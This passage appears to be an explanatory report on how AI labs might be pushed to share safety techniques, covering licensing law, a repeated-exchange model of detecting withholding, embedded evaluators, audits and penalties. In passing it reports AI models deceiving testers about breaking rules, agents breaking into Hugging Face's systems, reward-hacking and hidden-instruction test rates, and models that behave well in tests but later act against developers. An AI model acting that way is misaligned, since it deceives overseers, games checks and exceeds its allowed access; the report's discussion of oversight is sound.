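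A compulsory licensing law for AI could apply to Google's patent on automated red teaming. If a safety law required such thorough testing that labs had to use another model to write the questions, and Google refused to license its method, a court could order a licence and set a royalty. Without that testing requirement, nobody could argue that a lab needed the patent to comply. Compulsory licensing therefore works best alongside a firm safety standard, but current disclosure laws don't require any particular technique.

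There is no well-known case of a court ordering a licence under section 308. The conditions are strict, and companies may have found other ways to meet the limits. Patent owners may also have agreed to reasonable terms because they knew a court could impose them, in which case the law worked without being used. Either explanation could account for the lack of cases, so it is weak evidence that a similar rule would open many AI safety patents.

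A patent licence also doesn't give access to know-how that a company keeps secret. American pesticide law offers a partial model for sharing unpatented know-how. After an initial period of protection, a manufacturer can rely on safety tests that a competitor submitted to the government, if it offers to pay the competitor. If they can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. The manufacturer avoids repeating the tests, and the competitor recovers some of its costs.

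Monsanto challenged these rules in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. But it does not owe compensation to a company that submits data knowing that the government may use or disclose it. Congress would therefore have more freedom to make labs share safety methods they develop in the future than those they already keep secret.

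## How can labs detect and punish withholding?

The law doesn't make labs share their safety methods, so a sharing norm depends on somebody finding out what a lab has withheld and being willing to act on it. Secrecy makes this harder than patenting does. If Google sued a competitor over its red-teaming patent, the court records would be public, but keeping a technique secret leaves no comparable trace.

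### How often must labs catch each other?

Suppose two labs agree to exchange their new safety findings, and each has one finding per round. A lab loses c by sharing its finding and gains b by receiving the other's, so each gains b − c if both share. A lab that secretly keeps its finding still receives the other's, so it gains b instead of b − c.

The other lab discovers a withheld finding with probability q, and then stops sharing for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab places on the next round compared with the current one. The future of the exchange is then worth

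δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + δ³(b − c) + … = δ(b − c)/(1 − δ)

A lab that withholds loses this with probability q. It does better to share if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which means q × δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

δq(b − c) ≥ c(1 − δ)

Suppose b is 3 and c is 2. If δ is 0.9, the future of the exchange is worth 9, so the chance of detection must be at least about 22% to offset the gain of 2 from withholding. If δ is 0.75, the future is worth only 3, and the chance must be at least about 67%.

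A lab may give the next round less weight because it is impatient, or because it thinks there may not be one. For example, one lab might pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. The table assumes that labs discount the future only because there may not be a next round.

| Chance that the current round is the last | Average number of rounds, including this one | Minimum chance of detection |
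|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 11% |
| 10% (δ = 0.9) | 10 | 22% |
| 25% (δ = 0.75) | 4 | 67% |
| One third | 3 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | Even certain detection is not enough |

A lab that expects the race to end soon is harder to hold to the norm of sharing. If both labs knew which round would be the last, neither would share in it, because neither could be punished in a later round. Neither would then have a reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the start. Some leaders expect the race to be short. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that artificial general intelligence is "probably only a few short years away", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

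Labs could partly compensate by exchanging findings more often. If they expect the race to last a year, switching from quarterly to monthly exchanges raises the number of rounds from four to twelve and lowers the minimum chance of detection they need from 67% to 18%. This holds even if monthly findings are smaller, as long as the costs and benefits shrink together and withholding is no harder to detect.

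The model leaves out mistaken accusations. If there is a 5% chance each round that a mistaken accusation ends an honest exchange, future exchanges are worth less, and the chance of detection needed in the example rises from 22% to 37%. The results also depend heavily on b, the value of receiving a technique, and c, the cost of sharing one. In the earlier example of two labs with one technique each, b was $13 billion and c was $2.1 billion. With those values and δ at 0.9, a 2% chance of detection would be enough.

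Labs may also differ in how much they know. A lab that is far ahead in safety shares valuable findings and learns little in return. If b is smaller than c for that lab, it loses by taking part even if nobody cheats. Threatening to end the exchange therefore has the least effect on the lab whose know-how would help the others most.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main formal exchange belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which still had the same six members in June 2026, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information with one another, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

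- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it;
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

These are mostly warnings. A member that tells the others about a jailbreak has covered the first topic, even if it keeps its own fix secret. But members seem to have shared some methods too. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It does not say how many, or which members supplied them.

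The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" members to share. Neither announcement mentions a duty to share or a penalty for withholding. The full text is not public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, reports a failed attempt to find out how the Forum enforces the agreement, "if at all". Other members might privately complain about a firm that contributed nothing, but outsiders would not hear of it. In an issue brief from May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to "enable and incentivize" sharing, which suggests it relies on making sharing easier.

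That may still achieve a good deal. The same online writer suggests that a lab's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send other labs a finding they would not let them publish, because sending it carries less risk of bad publicity. In the model, this lowers c. If c fell from 2 to 1, the minimum chance of detection with δ at 0.9 would fall from 22% to about 6%.

### Tests of each other's models

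Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

The two companies later discussed a legally binding agreement to do this. Each would have been able to send questions to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original report, adds that the agreement would have excluded unreleased models and that the companies and their lawyers held the talks earlier in 2026.

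Accounts from September 2026 disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating a deal to test each other's AI. Mint wrote that they were, but the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, refers to the talks in the past tense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary, reports that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The deal had probably lapsed, and neither company appears to have announced a new one.

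Ehsan suggests two obstacles to labs testing each other's models. First, a tester could use the other model's answers to train its own, which may be why the companies discussed a ban on keeping data. Second, if a lab releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing about a dangerous fault, the victims of an accident can use the warning in court. Elon Musk has said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A lab that never agrees to the tests never receives the warning, so the fear of lawsuits can make a lab reluctant to learn about its own model's faults. Ehsan argues that only a rule for every lab would remove the advantage of refusing.

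### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Labs would pay for it, independent experts would hold most of its board seats, and labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

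The three companies later planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, doesn't appear to have launched yet.

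Stan reports that the Authority would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A duty to report incidents would cover one of the four kinds of safety know-how. The published plans would not require labs to share techniques, and the companies have not said how they would enforce any of the standards.

FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and expulsion matters because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. But a lab could leave a voluntary AI authority and keep selling its models, so the authority's best penalty would probably be to announce that the lab had broken its rules.

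### Comparing finished models

A secret technique can show up in how a model behaves. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems, publishes comparisons of different companies' models, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports some of its results. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Another measures how often attackers can control a model by hiding instructions in material it reads.

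| Test | Best result reported | Poor result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Hidden instructions, 15 attacks | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Google might learn from OpenAI about reward hacking, and Nvidia could probably learn from Google about hidden instructions. Competitors and journalists can use gaps this large to decide what to ask about, but the gaps don't prove that OpenAI or Google is withholding anything. A company may have already published its method, or competitors may know how to reduce the fault and have decided it would cost too much. The models also differ in size and price, and Google sells its Flash models as a cheaper, faster line.

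If a lab gets an unusually good score and won't explain how, the suspicion that it is withholding something grows. But scores can only raise this suspicion for faults that somebody can test for. A method for catching a model that behaves perfectly in tests and later acts against its developer would not improve any public score, even though it could be among the most valuable techniques to share.

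### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab with access to its systems and staff. That access might let them come across techniques that don't affect public scores. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this with "employee-like access".

In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the discussions, said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on.

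Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its discussions. It would let evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

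Redaction is a bigger problem for detecting withholding than for judging whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator can often report that a model deceives people without revealing how the lab trained it, but a withheld safety technique is itself the confidential information. Reuters describes a contract that lets a lab stop an evaluator from publishing such information without the lab's consent. A lab could allow evaluators to disclose that it has an unpublished method for a named problem, and how well the method works. This would keep the method itself secret while letting competitors know what to ask for.

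Reuters reports that people in the talks also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect each lab's secrets, but it would rule out evaluators working at both labs, who would be the most likely to notice that one had already solved a problem the other still faced.

The first arrangements at OpenAI are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to ITPro's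 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive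 conversation with that person.

OpenAI responded that there are no established standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly what limited its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

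The limits on staff contact make withholding much harder to detect. An unpublished method may be hard to recognise in thousands of files, but a researcher who worked on it can describe it in a minute. Employees are much less likely to mention such a method if they expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation beforehand.

Evaluators may also hold back because they want the lab to invite them again. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They told Reuters that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings.

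Commercial ties can have a similar effect. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. But evaluators have argued in an open letter that they should have no other significant business with a lab they assess.

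### Auditing decisions not to publish

OpenAI's four assessments cover the safety of its models and its tests. As the assessors and OpenAI have described them, none will check whether the company shares what it learns. To check this, auditors would need a list of the safety studies the company has not shared.

Auditors would only need to check a random sample of a lab's unpublished studies. If they examined 25 out of 100, they would have a 25% chance of reviewing any one study that the lab had wrongly withheld. That would just exceed the 22% chance of detection that the repeated exchange requires when δ is 0.9, provided the auditors recognised the problem and told the other labs. If δ were 0.75, they would have to examine 67.

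A lab could defeat this audit by leaving its best findings off the list. That would be harder if researchers had to register each study before starting it. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling patients. AI research has no single moment like the first patient's enrolment to serve as a deadline for registration, and much of it grows out of informal experiments. But large experiments use a lot of computing power, so auditors could check the list against the lab's computing records and ask about any that are missing.

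The White House accord's signatories could soon have auditors check for unpublished safety findings. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors' job is to monitor the safety of models, so a company would have to add a check for unpublished findings to their contract.

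### Employees who speak out

Employees know more than any auditor about what a lab withholds, but the law gives them little protection if they reveal it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or within the company.

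Keeping a safety technique secret is usually legal. Suppose a researcher's lab has an excellent method for stopping agents from hiding their mistakes, and she knows that a competitor's agents badly need it. Her lab's models are not dangerous and the lab has broken no law, so neither statute clearly protects her if she reports its decision to withhold the method. If she gives the competitor the method, the lab can fire and sue her.

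Her confidentiality agreement would probably forbid even a vague public statement about unpublished research. Companies can change such agreements under pressure. In 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from promises not to criticise it, after reports that people who refused to make them could lose their shares. But a promise not to criticise a company is much harder to defend in public than a promise to keep its technical secrets.

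A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how risky contact with outsiders can seem to staff. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

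OpenAI replied that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In its full statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it would keep working with outside safety organisations.

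Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects people at the company to speak less freely whoever is right. A researcher who is unsure what they may say will probably say less than they are allowed to, which makes withholding harder to detect even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings.

To avoid this effect, a lab could put in writing which safety topics its staff may discuss with evaluators. It could also let researchers who are refused permission to publish appeal to someone outside their own management. Legislators could protect employees who tell a government institute, in confidence, that their lab is withholding a technique that would prevent serious harm. The institute could then ask the lab for an explanation without publishing the secret.

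### Which punishments have people used?

Detecting withholding changes a lab's behaviour only if the lab faces consequences. Most possible punishments have only been proposed, or have worked only in other fields.

| Punishment | Has anyone used it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Yes, for example when British lawmakers criticised Google for publishing a system card late | Critics must first know about the withholding |
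| Loss of recruits | Apple relaxed its secrecy about AI research after it struggled to hire | Pay and access to the newest models attract people anyway |
| Exclusion from private exchanges | French chefs do this, but there is no known case among labs | The excluded lab's models may become less safe |
| Conditions on funding | Funders of the Human Genome Project did this | Labs do not depend on research grants |
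| Conditions on insurance | The nuclear operators' insurer does this | Insurers would need to know what labs have withheld |
| Conditions on government contracts | There is no known case involving withheld safety techniques | A government may want the best model whatever the lab withholds |

In the repeated-exchange model, labs punish a lab that withholds know-how by excluding it from further sharing. Real labs could do the same, though for antitrust reasons each should decide separately. But they would then stop telling the excluded lab how to avoid disasters, and a disaster there would harm them too. This makes the threat of exclusion less believable, particularly if the offender is a large developer.

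Labs could limit this damage by withholding only their methods from an offender and continuing to send urgent warnings. They could also make the exclusion temporary, but a milder punishment only works if detection is more likely. With b at 3, c at 2 and δ at 0.9, the offender loses about 3.1 from a four-round suspension, compared with 9 from permanent exclusion. The minimum chance of detection needed to deter withholding therefore rises from 22% to 65%.

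Investors could put pressure on labs even though research funders can't. Ehsan reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. A shareholder in both companies gains when one makes the other's models safer, and it keeps part of any competitive advantage that passes between them. Microsoft therefore has less reason than either lab to want a safety technique kept secret from the other. An insurer that covered several labs would have a similar incentive to favor sharing, because it would pay for an accident at one lab that another lab's technique could have prevented.

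A government could require its suppliers to share certain safety findings with other developers, or at least to let an auditor check what they withhold. Sharing would then help a lab win contracts. The current American administration seems unlikely to try this, since it cancelled earlier requirements for developers to give the government their safety test results (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

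Courts can punish a lab for harm its models cause. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The suit concerns OpenAI's own conduct. If a court orders large damages, other labs will have more reason to look for good safety techniques, but the owners of those techniques will have no new duty to share them and might be able to charge more for them.

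### Labs outside the group

These punishments have little effect on developers that never joined the group, which can't lose access to an exchange they aren't part of. In July 2026, xAI, the Chinese labs and nearly all small developers were outside the Frontier Model Forum.

xAI may be the easiest to include. It signed the White House accord, whose signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The Frontier Model Forum's planned exchange with non-members would also start with other leading developers. If xAI took part and found the exchange useful, the others would have something to take away.

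In the repeated-exchange model, a large lab has no reason to share with a small developer that has no findings to offer in return. Hassabis's original proposal would have exempted start-ups from testing. An exemption saves them money but doesn't give them know-how, so they will still depend on what labs publish or what the Forum chooses to pass on.

According to TechCentral, Hassabis wanted the same standards for every leading model, wherever it came from, but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. American labs could try to keep their safety techniques from Chinese labs until those labs reciprocated, but this would be risky because an accident in China could harm people everywhere. Some Chinese labs already share a good deal. Zhipu, for example, releases models for anyone to download, and its founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

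Downloadable models from two Chinese developers, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai) and Moonshot, were among the worst in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. These developers and their models' users might benefit more than most from better techniques. A published method would reach them, but a private exchange among American labs would not, however well its members enforced it.
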